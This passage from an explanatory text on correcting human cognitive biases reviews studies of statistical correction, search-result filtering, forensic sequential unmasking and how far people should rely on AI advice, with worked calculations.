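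Statistical correction is better than debiasing when people make the same sort of estimate repeatedly, soon learn the true values, and only need the final number to be right. It requires no willpower or insight, and people can't forget to apply it. Goodwin found that correcting sales forecasts this way would save money. Blanc and Setzer found that it made experts' forecasts of company cash flow more accurate overall.

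It fails when the bias varies from task to task. Suppose the builder's estimates are 40% too high for kitchens but correct for bathrooms. With equal numbers of each, the average error is still 20%, and the program still divides everything by 1.2. For jobs that really cost £10,000:

| Job | Builder's estimate | Corrected estimate | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | £14,000 | £11,667 | £4,000 | £1,667 |
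| Bathroom | £10,000 | £8,333 | £0 | £1,667 |

The average error falls from £2,000 to £1,667, so the correction appears to work, but it makes every bathroom estimate worse. Blanc and Setzer found a similar pattern in their cash-flow data, where the largest corrections produced both the greatest improvements and the greatest deteriorations.

Separate corrections for kitchens and bathrooms would solve the builder's problem if the program had enough past jobs of each kind. The correction could also introduce errors if the builder found out about it and started to estimate correctly. The program would then cut a correct estimate of £10,000 to £8,333 until it had collected enough new data.

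Anchoring is particularly hard to correct this way, because its direction depends on the anchor. A program that knows the anchor could try to subtract its influence. Suppose that an appraiser's final valuation is 40% the list price and 60% the appraiser's own opinion:

- Own opinion = (final valuation − 0.4 × list price) ÷ 0.6
- For a list price of £400,000 and a final valuation of £340,000: (£340,000 − £160,000) ÷ 0.6 = £300,000

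The 40% would have to come from a group average, because scores for individual susceptibility to anchoring are so unreliable. If this appraiser had ignored the list price and reached £340,000 from comparable sales, the program would take £40,000 off a sound valuation.

Blanc and Setzer proposed a compromise in which experts submit their own forecast, see a corrected one with a note about their possible bias, and then accept or change it. Experts who know why a case is unusual can then reject a bad correction, but overconfident experts may also reject good ones. People are often overconfident about numbers. In a study by Klayman and colleagues, people gave ranges they were 90% sure contained the right answer, but the ranges contained it less than half the time.

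### A second opinion on a used car

A statistical model can also make its own estimate from the facts of the case, without using the person's answer or the anchor. Haag, Stingl and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming Anchoring Bias*, tested this in two online experiments with 390 people in Germany, who estimated fair market prices for six used cars from real advertisements. A model trained on 34,232 other listings predicted a price for each car from features other than its asking price. The program then compared the two figures and showed a traffic light:

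- Green: the asking price was within 10% of the prediction
- Yellow: it was more than 10% but no more than 20% away
- Red: it was more than 20% away

For example, one Opel Corsa had an asking price of €7,500, and the model predicted €5,193, so the light was red. Some participants saw the light, some saw a chart of how the car's features affected the prediction, some saw both and some saw neither.

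Asking prices raised people's average estimate from €9,419 to €10,925, a small effect (d = 0.20). This brought the estimates closer to the model's predictions for the six cars, which averaged about €13,970. Haag and colleagues also found smaller errors in the experiment with asking prices than in the one without. Hiding the prices would have removed the anchor but probably made the estimates worse.

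Haag and colleagues concluded that the traffic light reduced anchoring on unfair prices, but their published figures provide little evidence of this. When the light was green, people who saw it gave estimates €1,917 closer to the asking price than people with no aid, which suggests that it made them trust fair prices more. When it was red, this pull towards the price was €2,376 weaker, so their estimates were about €459 further from the asking price than those of people with no aid. The standard error of the €459 difference works out at roughly €830, so the difference could easily be chance.

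The chart on its own did not reduce anchoring. None of the aids significantly improved accuracy when people could see an asking price. The light reduced the average error by about €325, and the light and chart together reduced it by about €475, both well within the margin of error. These results are especially disappointing because Haag and colleagues used the model's prediction as the correct price, so people could score well by agreeing with it.

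When the researchers tested the model on other listings, its predictions were off by about 10% on average, which is as much as the whole margin for a green light. The model had also learnt from asking prices rather than sale prices, so if sellers on the site generally ask too much, it will give inflated prices a green light.

A buyer who sees a red traffic light on a €7,500 car knows that the price is probably wrong but, as with a warning, still has to guess the right one. Showing the model's estimate of €5,193 would give the buyer a figure to start from, although that figure could itself become an anchor.

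## Search tools that filter, reorder or withhold information

A search tool can control which evidence people see, in what order and when, and leave the conclusion to them, without giving them a figure that could become a new anchor. Such filtering can make people's reading less one-sided, and it often changes what they believe. There is much less evidence that it makes their beliefs more accurate, partly because few experiments have used questions with a known answer.

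### Two tools for health searches

An experiment at the University of New South Wales did use such questions. The 227 participants, all students, were asked, for example, whether vitamin C helps to prevent colds and whether people can catch hepatitis B from a kiss on the cheek. The researchers had agreed the right answers with a general practitioner and two public health academics. Each student got six questions at random from a set of eight, and answered each one before and after searching medical sources online. The students used an ordinary search engine for the first two questions and modified versions for the other four.

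Lau and Coiera (2007), in *Do People Experience Cognitive Biases while Searching for Information?*, reported the results for the ordinary search engine:

| Answer before searching | Right after searching | Wrong after searching |
|---|---|---|
| Right (192 answers) | 181 (94.3%) | 11 (5.7%) |
| Wrong (111 answers) | 69 (62.2%) | 42 (37.8%) |

Searching raised the overall share of right answers from 63% to 83%, but students who started with a wrong answer were much less likely to finish with the right one. Lau and Coiera called this anchoring on the first answer. They reasoned that people who read similar evidence should reach similar conclusions, whatever they believed beforehand.

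That standard is too strict, because some of the students who started with the right answer presumably knew it and had good reason to keep it. A tool could also close the gap without increasing the number of right answers, if both groups finished with 83% right.

Lau and Coiera also tested whether the order in which students read documents affected their answers. They classed a document as favouring the right answer if students who answered correctly were more likely to have read it than students who answered incorrectly. Students' final answers agreed with 92.4% of the documents they had read first and 83.8% of those they had read last, so early documents seemed to have more influence. In an earlier study of 75 doctors and nurses, first answers also tended to persist, but reading order made no clear difference.

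In the doctoral thesis *The impact of cognitive biases on information searching and decision making*, Lau (2006) reported how well two modified search engines worked. One had a tool for keeping documents, meant to counter order effects. The other had a tool for marking documents as for or against an answer, meant to counter anchoring.

| Tool | Change in the bias | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
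| Keeping documents | Order effect no longer significant (p = 0.34, compared with 0.026 on the ordinary engine) | No significant improvement (p = 0.23) |
| Marking documents for or against | Anchoring still strong (p < 0.001) | 10.3 percentage points more of the wrong first answers corrected (p = 0.10) |

One tool seemed to remove a bias but did not improve the answers. The other, which sorted evidence into two piles, may have improved the answers but left the bias in place. Sorting evidence this way resembles considering the opposite, so it might help people who are wrong without reducing the influence of anyone's first answer.

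Both results are weak. An effect can be significant with one tool and not with another even if the tools work equally well, so only a direct comparison could show that keeping documents reduced the order effect. Students also used the ordinary engine first, and practice or boredom could explain some of the differences. Lau added that some of the interface changes could make biases worse.

Lau and Coiera (2008), in *Impact of Web Searching and Social Feedback on Consumer Decision Making*, found that students' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Showing such tools only to people who feel unsure might therefore miss people who are confident but wrong.

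### Labelling and hiding agreeable results

Many searches are about disputed questions, which have no answer key, so researchers usually measure what people click on. *Nudges to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search on Debated Topics* (Rieger, Draws and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered studies with 282 and 307 people. Participants had firm views on one of four topics, such as whether students should wear school uniforms or milk is healthy. Each saw 12 search results, six on each side.

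On some pages, four of the results that agreed with the participant carried a warning about confirmation bias. Some of these pages also hid the four results until the participant clicked a button. Other pages put the warnings on four results picked at random, to test the effect of mistakes by the software. The table shows the average share of participants' clicks that went to results they agreed with.

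| Page | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary results | 58% | 53% |
| Agreeable results labelled | Not tested | 41% |
| Agreeable results labelled and hidden | 34% | 34% |
| Random results labelled and hidden | 55% | 56% |

Hiding agreeable results clearly changed what people read, but it overcorrected, leading them to open about two opposing results for every agreeable one. People who saw the ordinary page already opened nearly equal numbers of each, probably because the page itself was balanced.

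Hiding results seems to work mainly because people skip anything that takes an extra click. In the second study, 56% of those with hidden results never opened one. Rieger and colleagues concluded that hiding risks manipulating people, and preferred labels alone, because people appeared to avoid labelled results only when the label was correct. That would mean they were reading and thinking about the labels. But the test of this pattern gave p = 0.02, which missed the threshold of 0.005 that the researchers had set because they were testing ten hypotheses. The size of the labels' benefit is also uncertain, since the fall from 53% to 41% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, before any correction for multiple comparisons.

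The different pages had no detectable effect on how much people's opinions changed. In the second study, even people who clicked on nothing moved about one point towards the other side on a seven-point scale, roughly as much as those who read something. The titles may have persuaded them, but regression to the mean is at least as likely an explanation, because the study admitted only people with firm views.

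Rieger and colleagues also excluded 228 of the 510 people recruited for the first study, many because they clicked on nothing or left the page within a minute. Many everyday searches are like that, so the results apply best to people who search with some care.

### Adding the other side

Recommendation systems usually suggest more of what a person already likes. *The Case for Preference-Inconsistent Recommendations* proposes giving learners recommendations that contradict their preferences, to encourage critical thinking. Schwind and Buder (2012), in *Reducing confirmation bias and evaluation bias*, asked when such recommendations work, and treated people's choice of what to read separately from how they rate it. The distinction matters because getting people to open the other side's articles addresses selective exposure but not biased assimilation.

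A search engine can also correct for the way people word their searches. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, ran 21 studies with 9,906 people in total. They found that people's search terms leaned towards what they already believed about topics such as caffeine, crime and nuclear energy. The correlations between beliefs and search terms were small, from 0.13 to 0.34. The strongest was for foods and drinks that people had chosen themselves, and only 8% of those people said they had worded the search to confirm their view.

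Even a slightly biased query can affect people's beliefs, because the search engine returns results that match it. In six of the studies, people searched Google for one of two assigned phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Their beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the phrase, with d ranging from 0.29 to 1.39 depending on the topic. In another study, 52% of students who had searched for the benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

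The search phrases themselves did not seem to cause the difference. When Leung and Urminsky showed everyone the same page of results but told different groups it came from different searches, the groups' beliefs did not differ.

They then tried several remedies, mostly for searches about caffeine and health:

| Remedy | People in the study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Doing a second search | 130 | Earlier beliefs predicted final beliefs at least as well as after one search |
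| Thinking beforehand about how the opposite search might have changed one's beliefs | 431 | Gap between people with opposite searches fell from 1.67 to 0.87 points |
| Searching for "caffeine health benefits and risks" instead of one's own phrase | 751 | Link between earlier and later beliefs weakened from 0.64 to 0.55 |
| Alternating results for one's own phrase with results for the broad one | 193 | Average belief became more favourable to caffeine, from 4.22 to 4.72 |

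Leung and Urminsky's figures do not clearly support their conclusion that changing the algorithm works better than prompting the user. The prompt, a form of considering the opposite, roughly halved the gap in beliefs, while the broad-search algorithm only slightly weakened the influence of earlier beliefs. They measured the two remedies in different ways, so the results do not clearly show which works better.

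The rise from 4.22 to 4.72 is also hard to interpret as an improvement. People's own phrases tended to bring up health risks, so adding broader results made them think better of caffeine. But in a similar study, a page of results about benefits alone made people's beliefs more favourable still. It is encouraging that people responded to what the search engine gave them, since they could have ignored results they disagreed with, but these studies do not show that their beliefs about caffeine became more accurate. People also rated the broader results as just as useful and relevant as the narrow ones, so a company might be able to broaden its results without annoying its users.

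Some newer systems rank results by the quality of the reporting instead of the side it takes. *Bias-Mitigating News Search with BiasRank* describes a method that moves objective news reports up the page and slanted ones down. Its developers tested it on a collection of news stories and measured how much bias remained in the results and how much relevance was lost. They did not measure how readers respond to the new order, and readers may still scroll down to the story they prefer.

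### Balanced and representative selections

A calculation shows how much a perfect filter could do. Suppose a reader wants a claim to be true but starts with even odds. Each report in favour of the claim doubles the odds, and each report against it halves them. The available reports are evenly split, and the reader has time for six.

- The reader picks four agreeable reports and two disagreeable ones: 2⁴ ÷ 2² = 4, so the odds are 4 to 1
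- A balanced filter supplies three of each: 2³ ÷ 2³ = 1, so the odds are 1 to 1

The filter has removed the whole error, because the reader's only mistake was in choosing what to read. Now suppose the reader also gives reports that contradict their view only half the weight they deserve. Each one then divides the odds by √2 (about 1.4) instead of 2, so it takes two to shift the odds as much as one should.

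- The reader's own selection: 2⁴ ÷ (√2)² = 8, so the odds are 8 to 1
- The balanced set: 2³ ÷ (√2)³ ≈ 2.8, so the odds are about 2.8 to 1

Balanced reading helps this reader a good deal but doesn't fully correct the bias. Because the reader discounts opposing evidence by half, the filter would have to supply two agreeable reports and four disagreeable ones to bring them to even odds (2² ÷ (√2)⁴ = 1). People read roughly that mix when Rieger and colleagues hid agreeable results, so showing more opposing than supporting reports might be right for such a reader. But a reader who weighed the same six reports fairly would end at 4 to 1 against the claim. The software would therefore need to know how much each person discounts opposing evidence, and the attempts to measure individual susceptibility to anchoring are not a promising precedent.

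A more serious problem arises when the evidence is not evenly split. Suppose that five out of every six reports support the claim, and the reader weighs them all fairly:

- A balanced set of three and three: 1 to 1
- A representative set of five and one: 2⁵ ÷ 2 = 16, so the odds are 16 to 1

The balanced filter creates a false balance that leaves even an unbiased reader badly misinformed. It does even more harm to a reader who dislikes the claim and gives supporting reports half the weight they deserve. That reader would end at about 2.8 to 1 against the claim after seeing the balanced set, but at about 2.8 to 1 in favour after seeing the representative one.

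Forced balance makes no sense for some of the health questions in Lau and Coiera's experiment. One asked whether people can get AIDS from a mosquito bite, and a page with three articles supporting each answer would be worse than an ordinary page of results. Sometimes, though, a balanced page also represents the evidence accurately. In *Confirmation Bias in Web-Based Search*, Schweiger, Oeberst and Cress (2014) studied searches about treatments for depression. The public tends to think psychotherapy works better than drugs, but the evidence they cited shows the two to be about equally effective, so an even split of articles would be fair.

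Software can balance results much more easily than it can make them representative, because balance requires only identifying which side each document takes. A representative filter requires an estimate of how strongly the evidence favours each side, which is often what the user is trying to find out. Counting web pages does not provide that estimate. If the five supporting reports all describe the same trial, they should count once, and the odds fall from 16:1 to 1:1 (2 ÷ 2). A filter that sampled pages in proportion to their number would reflect what people publish rather than what researchers have found.

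A representative selection is therefore practical mainly where experts have already reviewed the research, as they have for vitamin C and colds. Even then, it may be simpler to put the review at the top of the page. A balanced selection suits questions that depend on values, such as whether schools should require uniforms, and questions on which nobody has yet reviewed the evidence.

### Base rates and vivid examples

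Neither a balanced nor a representative selection of results works well against availability bias, because the problem is relying on examples at all. Suppose a drug gives one patient in 1,000 a severe rash, and someone searches for other patients' experiences. A balanced page, with three stories of a rash and three of no trouble, makes the risk look like 50%. A representative page of six stories would include no rash about 99.4% of the time (0.999⁶), so most readers would never learn of the risk.

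The reader needs the base rate, meaning how often the rash occurs among everyone who takes the drug. A search engine could show this figure next to the results. *Manipulating Google's Knowledge Graph Box to Counter Biased Information Processing* describes a similar approach for searches about vaccination, using the information box on Google's results page.

People may still neglect the base rate if a patient's story distracts them from it, as the personality sketches seemed to do in the experiment with engineers and lawyers. Putting the base rate before the stories might help, but none of the search experiments described here tested whether this counteracts availability bias.

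### Withholding context in forensic science

A filter can also withhold information until a person has made a first judgement. Forensic scientists developed a procedure for this, linear sequential unmasking, because what they know about a case can affect how they see the evidence. In an early experiment described in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, researchers led fingerprint examiners to believe that a suspect had confessed or had an alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements of the same prints. A review by Cooper and Meterko, cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, found 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines that showed an influence of confirmation bias.

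Information that examiners need can also mislead them. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. An official inquiry pointed to circular reasoning, in which examiners work backwards from the suspect's print and start to find its features in the crime-scene print. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory adopted a more linear approach partly in response.

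For a handwriting expert, the steps would be:

- Someone else removes information that the expert does not need, such as the suspect's confession.
- The expert examines the disputed document alone, and records the letter forms and an opinion of them.
- The expert then sees the suspect's handwriting and compares the two.
- Any other relevant information follows, starting with whatever is most objective, most relevant and least likely to bias.

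The last step comes from an expanded version of the procedure. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* sets out this version and those three criteria, which often support the same order. For example, a detective should watch camera footage before reading witness statements, because the footage is more objective and less suggestive. But the criteria can also conflict, since the evidence from a witness who knows the suspect may be both the most relevant and the most suggestive.

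The written record matters as much as the delay. If the expert changes the description of a letter after seeing the suspect's handwriting, the record shows the change, and a colleague can check whether the feature is really there.

The fingerprint experiments are good evidence of the problem, but they did not compare examiners who followed the procedure with examiners who didn't. A proper test would give both groups prints from known sources and count false and missed matches. The closest evidence is Celniker's finding, from outside forensic science, that people judge research with less partisan bias when they rate it before learning the result.

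Recording an early judgement could also backfire if it commits the examiner to a first opinion. Chaxel and colleagues suspected that preliminary decisions have this effect. This is a reason for the examiner to describe features first, such as the shape of each letter, and give a verdict later.

### Deciding what is irrelevant

Some forensic scientists object that context makes their decisions more accurate, since a confession, for example, is evidence of guilt. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* cites a mathematical model by Bill Thompson against this view. In the model, irrelevant information leads examiners to declare a match on weaker grounds, which can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

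Double counting is another reason to keep the confession from the examiner. Suppose a court starts with even odds of guilt, a confession multiplies the odds by 4, and a fingerprint properly multiplies them by 5:

- The examiner knows nothing of the confession and reports 5: 4 × 5 = 20, so the odds are 20 to 1
- The examiner allows for the confession and reports 20, and the court then counts the confession again: 4 × 20 = 80, so the odds are 80 to 1

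The examiner in the second case may have reached a more accurate view of who left the print, but has made the court's verdict less reliable. Whether information is relevant therefore depends on a person's job. The confession is relevant to the court, which has to combine all the evidence, but not to the examiner, who has to report on one part of it.

A patient's history of heart failure is relevant to the physician's diagnosis, so software could justifiably hide the mention of it in a triage note for a few minutes, but not for the whole visit. In an emergency, even a short delay might be dangerous, so the physician would need a way to override the software.

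People who search the web also have to combine the evidence themselves, but they usually don't know what a filter has removed or why. A laboratory can appoint a colleague to read the whole file and decide what the examiner should see, and a defence lawyer can later challenge that decision. A search company makes such decisions for millions of people through its software, and its mistakes are harder to spot. Keeping withheld results one click away is a weak safeguard, because in the second study by Rieger and colleagues, 65% of the people whose hidden results had been picked at random opened none of them.

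## AI recommendations that become anchors themselves

Search tools leave people to draw their own conclusions, but many AI systems supply one, such as a diagnosis, a risk score or a percentage. People who see it before answering may shift their answer towards it, as they would towards an asking price. Unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, the recommendation is often better than the person's own guess, so shifting towards it may be the right thing to do.

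### Pathologists and an AI's estimate

Before a laboratory tests a tumour sample for mutations, a pathologist estimates what percentage of its cells are tumour cells, because the test can miss a mutation if the sample has too few of them. Counting the cells would take too long, so pathologists usually judge by eye, and their estimates vary widely.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 experts estimate this percentage for 20 images. All but three were qualified pathologists, and 15 had more than 15 years' experience. After a two-week break, they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working program that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others. In each round, the experts had ten seconds per image for half of the images and no time limit for the rest. The table shows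 their average error in percentage points.

| Round | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

The AI significantly reduced the experts' errors. To measure how far it moved them, researchers use the weight on advice, the score from the advice-taking studies described earlier:

- Weight on advice = (final answer − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)
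- For a first estimate of 40, advice of 60 and a final answer of 50: 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5

Using a regression, Rosbach and colleagues estimated that experts gave an average weight of 0.44 to the AI's figure and 0.55 to their own first estimate. The AI's weight was 0.41 without a time limit and 0.48 with one. According to earlier research they cite, people usually move only about 30% of the way towards advice.

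Some of this movement would probably have happened without the AI. Experts who judge the same image twice often give different answers, and the experiment had no control group that repeated the task unaided. Suppose the true percentage is 30, an expert first guesses 45, and the AI's figure is 32. If the expert ignores the AI but looks more carefully and answers 35, the weight on advice is still 0.77 (10 ÷ 13). The regression has the same weakness, because the AI's figures and the experts' second answers would both tend to rise and fall with the true percentage even if the experts never saw the AI's figures.

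The experts gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. They therefore seem to have recognised much of the bad advice without ignoring it completely. But regression to the mean would also produce part of this difference, because advice counts as good here whenever the expert's first estimate was worse.

More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Reliance, measured from 0 to 1, fell by 0.06 with each step up through four levels of experience. It also fell by 0.03 for each extra point of confidence in the unaided estimate, on a five-point scale, and rose by 0.08 for each extra point of confidence in the answer given with the AI. In the last case, reliance may have raised confidence, since an expert whose answer matches the AI's has a reason to feel confident. The measure ignores whether an estimate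 moves towards or away from the AI's advice. Someone who started at 40, saw advice of 60 and moved down to 20 would score 0.33 despite moving away from it.

### Right answers overturned by wrong advice

Automation bias means accepting a machine's wrong recommendation when one would have judged correctly without it. To count such cases, Rosbach and colleagues checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for one common kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 judgements made with the AI, experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold. They went from right to wrong in 38 cases (about 7% of the 560) and from wrong to right in 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

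The average error fell even though at least as many switches did harm as good. This is possible because an answer can get closer to the truth and still cross to the wrong side of the threshold. For example, if a sample has 27% tumour cells, an expert who moves from 40% to 24% cuts the error from 13 points to 3 but would now wrongly reject the sample. Not all of the 38 cases were near misses like this, because the final answers in them were wrong by an average of 24 points. These 38 cases were equally common with and without the time limit (19 each), but their average error was larger with it (28 points against 19).

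*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues with much more alarming results. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
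|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. They also can't be compared with the 7% among pathologists, which is a share of all judgements, including those where the AI was right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises another simulated study, in which 223 health professionals did far better with correct AI advice than without it, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were alone.

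Physicians may be more careful with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which only some physicians had material from a chatbot. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two groups' clinical notes apart, so there was no sign that physicians had simply copied the chatbot. This kind of test could still miss a change in a few diagnoses.

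### How far a person should move

Moving halfway towards advice is a bias only if halfway is the wrong distance. Suppose a person's errors have a spread (standard deviation) of 20 points and an AI's errors have a spread of 10. Both are right on average, and their errors are independent, so knowing one's mistake would not help to predict the other's. If w is the weight on advice, the spread of the final answer's errors is:

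- √((1 − w)² × 20² + w² × 10²)

This is smallest when w = 20² ÷ (20² + 10²) = 400 ÷ 500 = 0.8.

| Weight on advice | Spread of errors |
|---|---|
| 0 (the person alone) | 20.0 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 |
| 1 (the AI alone) | 10.0 |

A person who moves halfway toward the AI's estimate therefore moves too little, and does slightly worse than someone who copies it. The person's own estimate is still useful, because a weighted average of 80% AI and 20% person is more accurate than either alone.

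The best weight depends on these assumptions. If the AI's answers are 15 points too high on average, its mean squared error rises from 100 to 325 (10² + 15²), and the best weight falls to 400 ÷ 725, or about 0.55. If the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, the person's estimate adds less. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the best weight on the original AI, without the 15-point bias, is (400 − 100) ÷ (500 − 200) = 1, so the person does best by copying its answer.

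In the pathology experiment, the AI's estimate was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate in 297 cases and further away in 234. The two were therefore roughly equally good, and if their errors were independent, the best average weight to give the AI's estimate was near 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues called the experts' shift towards the AI a moderate anchoring effect, but on average the experts seem to have moved about the right distance. The individual cases in which they abandoned a right answer are clearer failures, though some of those are unavoidable when the advice is imperfect.

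### A dispute over the word "anchoring"

Two earlier experiments are hard to interpret for the same reason. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, showed people an AI's prediction of whether a student would pass a course and asked them to make their own, using facts such as the student's absences and past failures. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, and chose 15 practice cases on which it was.

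In the first experiment, 47 people then judged 36 more cases. The researchers had reversed eight correct AI predictions, and only 58% of the predictions people saw were right. People had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case. On the reversed cases, they disagreed with the AI 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The trend only just reached statistical significance. Rastogi and colleagues concluded that people start from the AI's answer and need time to adjust away from it.

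The second experiment had 479 participants and an AI that was right 60% of the time. Participants saw three useful facts that the AI did not have. Some groups got more time on cases where the AI's confidence in its prediction was low.

| Group | Right on all cases | Right when the AI was wrong and had low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, 18 seconds | 61.5% | 36.4% |
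| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, 25 seconds if its confidence was low, otherwise 10 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Rastogi and colleagues argue that the AI's answers anchored people. People knew enough to get most of the cases in the last column right without the AI, but those who saw its answer did much worse, even when both groups had 25 seconds. Telling people how confident the AI was, along with giving them more time, recovered some of the lost accuracy.

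Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objected that participants were following advice they had good reason to trust. The researchers had told them that the AI was 85% accurate and shown them practice cases that confirmed it. Collins argued that using information is not a bias just because it turns out to be misleading.

A formula from Rastogi and colleagues makes this objection more precise. In their model, people multiply the odds from the facts, from the AI's answer and from their earlier beliefs, and each set of odds is raised to some power. An unbiased person uses a power of 1 throughout, and anchoring means using a higher power for the AI. Suppose the facts suggest by 3 to 1 that a student will fail, the AI predicts a pass, and there is no other reason to expect either result:

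- If the AI is 85% accurate, its answer multiplies the odds on a pass by 0.85 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 5.7, so they are 5.7 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.9 to 1 in favour of a pass
- If the AI is 60% accurate, its answer multiplies them by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, so they are 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5, or 2 to 1 in favour of a fail

A participant who believed what the researchers said should therefore have agreed with the AI, even without anchoring. Someone who analysed that participant's odds using the AI's true accuracy of 60% would have to raise the odds implied by that accuracy to a power of about 4.3 to explain them, and would wrongly conclude that the participant was severely biased.

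The effect of time is also ambiguous. A person with only ten seconds to read the facts knows less about the student, so it makes sense to rely on the AI more. This could explain why time mattered here and for the pathologists, but hurrying people did not increase anchoring when they estimated river lengths.

Collins also pointed out that when the AI was right, people who had it did better than people who didn't, which is why overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups. Collins thinks the usual problem is that people adjust too far from good advice, and cites Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies, which found that people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

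Collins's objection shows that agreement with an AI is poor evidence of anchoring, but it doesn't show that anchoring is absent. A better test is to vary when people see the same figure, because its value as information doesn't depend on the order. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports a preregistered study of this kind, with 312 people recruited. Participants gave estimates closer to the anchor when they saw it before the other information than when they saw it afterwards. The published effect size is 0.52, although the published averages and standard deviations suggest a value nearer 0.8. Either effect size supports asking people for their own judgement before they see the AI's.

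### Deciding first, waiting or asking for advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs meant to make people think before they accept advice. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave advice with an explanation, and it was wrong on a quarter of the questions. In one design, people answered before seeing the advice and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for it. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

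| Outcome | No AI | Advice shown at once | The three designs combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong advice | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The three designs reduced automation bias but did not make people significantly more accurate overall. The figures imply that when the advice was right, people chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with the designs, compared with 72% when they saw the advice immediately. The designs apparently made people less likely to follow advice, whether it was right or wrong, which is the pattern Collins noticed in the student experiments.

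The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over waiting. People also tended to give the lowest ratings to the designs that protected them best. Staff at a hospital that introduced one might therefore look for ways around it.

Making people do more work can also discourage them from checking. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people review figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. This group made fewer corrections and missed more errors, but wrongly "corrected" fewer good figures. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, with no clear difference after adjustment for participants' characteristics.

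Beck and colleagues also varied whether the AI's first three figures were all correct or all wrong. This made no difference to how people judged the later figures, so participants do not seem to have anchored on a first impression of the AI. A bonus for accuracy made no difference either. People who were sceptical of AI were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, but four of the seven later figures were wrong. Scepticism could do more harm than good with a system that was right 95% of the time.

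### Advice against the availability heuristic

Most tests of AI advice concern anchoring or automation bias. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating cognitive bias with clinical decision support systems*, designed some of their tasks to trigger availability bias instead. Their online experiment involved 103 physicians and medical students. To counteract availability bias, the system showed how common a disease was. In other tasks, which encouraged people to judge by resemblance, it described a typical case.

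Participants' estimates of a disease's probability changed significantly when they saw the figures on how common it was, but not when they saw the descriptions of typical cases. This supports displaying base rates, although a changed estimate is not necessarily more accurate.

Küper and colleagues also compared people who formed an opinion before seeing the system's information with people who saw it immediately. Neither the timing nor people's experience or confidence significantly affected whether they changed their estimates. With 103 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but it does not support the idea that deciding first makes people much more or less open to a base rate.

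### The cost of an early answer

When people answer before seeing an AI's recommendation, their answer records what they know, and their errors are more likely to be independent of the AI's. But they may also become committed to that answer, as with forensic examiners. Confirmation bias could then lead a physician who has written "heart failure" to look harder for flaws in an AI's suggestion of a blood clot.

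*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) provides some evidence on how firmly people hold to early answers. It examined 206 cases in which one of 27 participants answered first and the AI then gave a different answer. People switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they had the lowest confidence in their own, and 35.9% of the time when they had the highest. The link between confidence and switching remained after adjusting for whether the person and the AI were right. This does not prove confirmation bias, since it is sensible to keep an answer supported by good evidence, but it suggests that people would often keep a wrong answer they were confident in, even when given good advice.

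Whether it helps to answer before seeing the AI's figure depends on whether the person or the AI is more accurate. The table applies the earlier formula to a person who commits to an answer first and then gives the AI's figure a weight of 0.3, and to one who nearly copies the AI, giving its figure a weight of 0.95.

| Typical errors | Spread with a weight of 0.3 | Spread with a weight of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
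| Person 20, AI 10 | 14.3 | 9.6 |
| Person 10, AI 20 | 9.2 | 19.0 |

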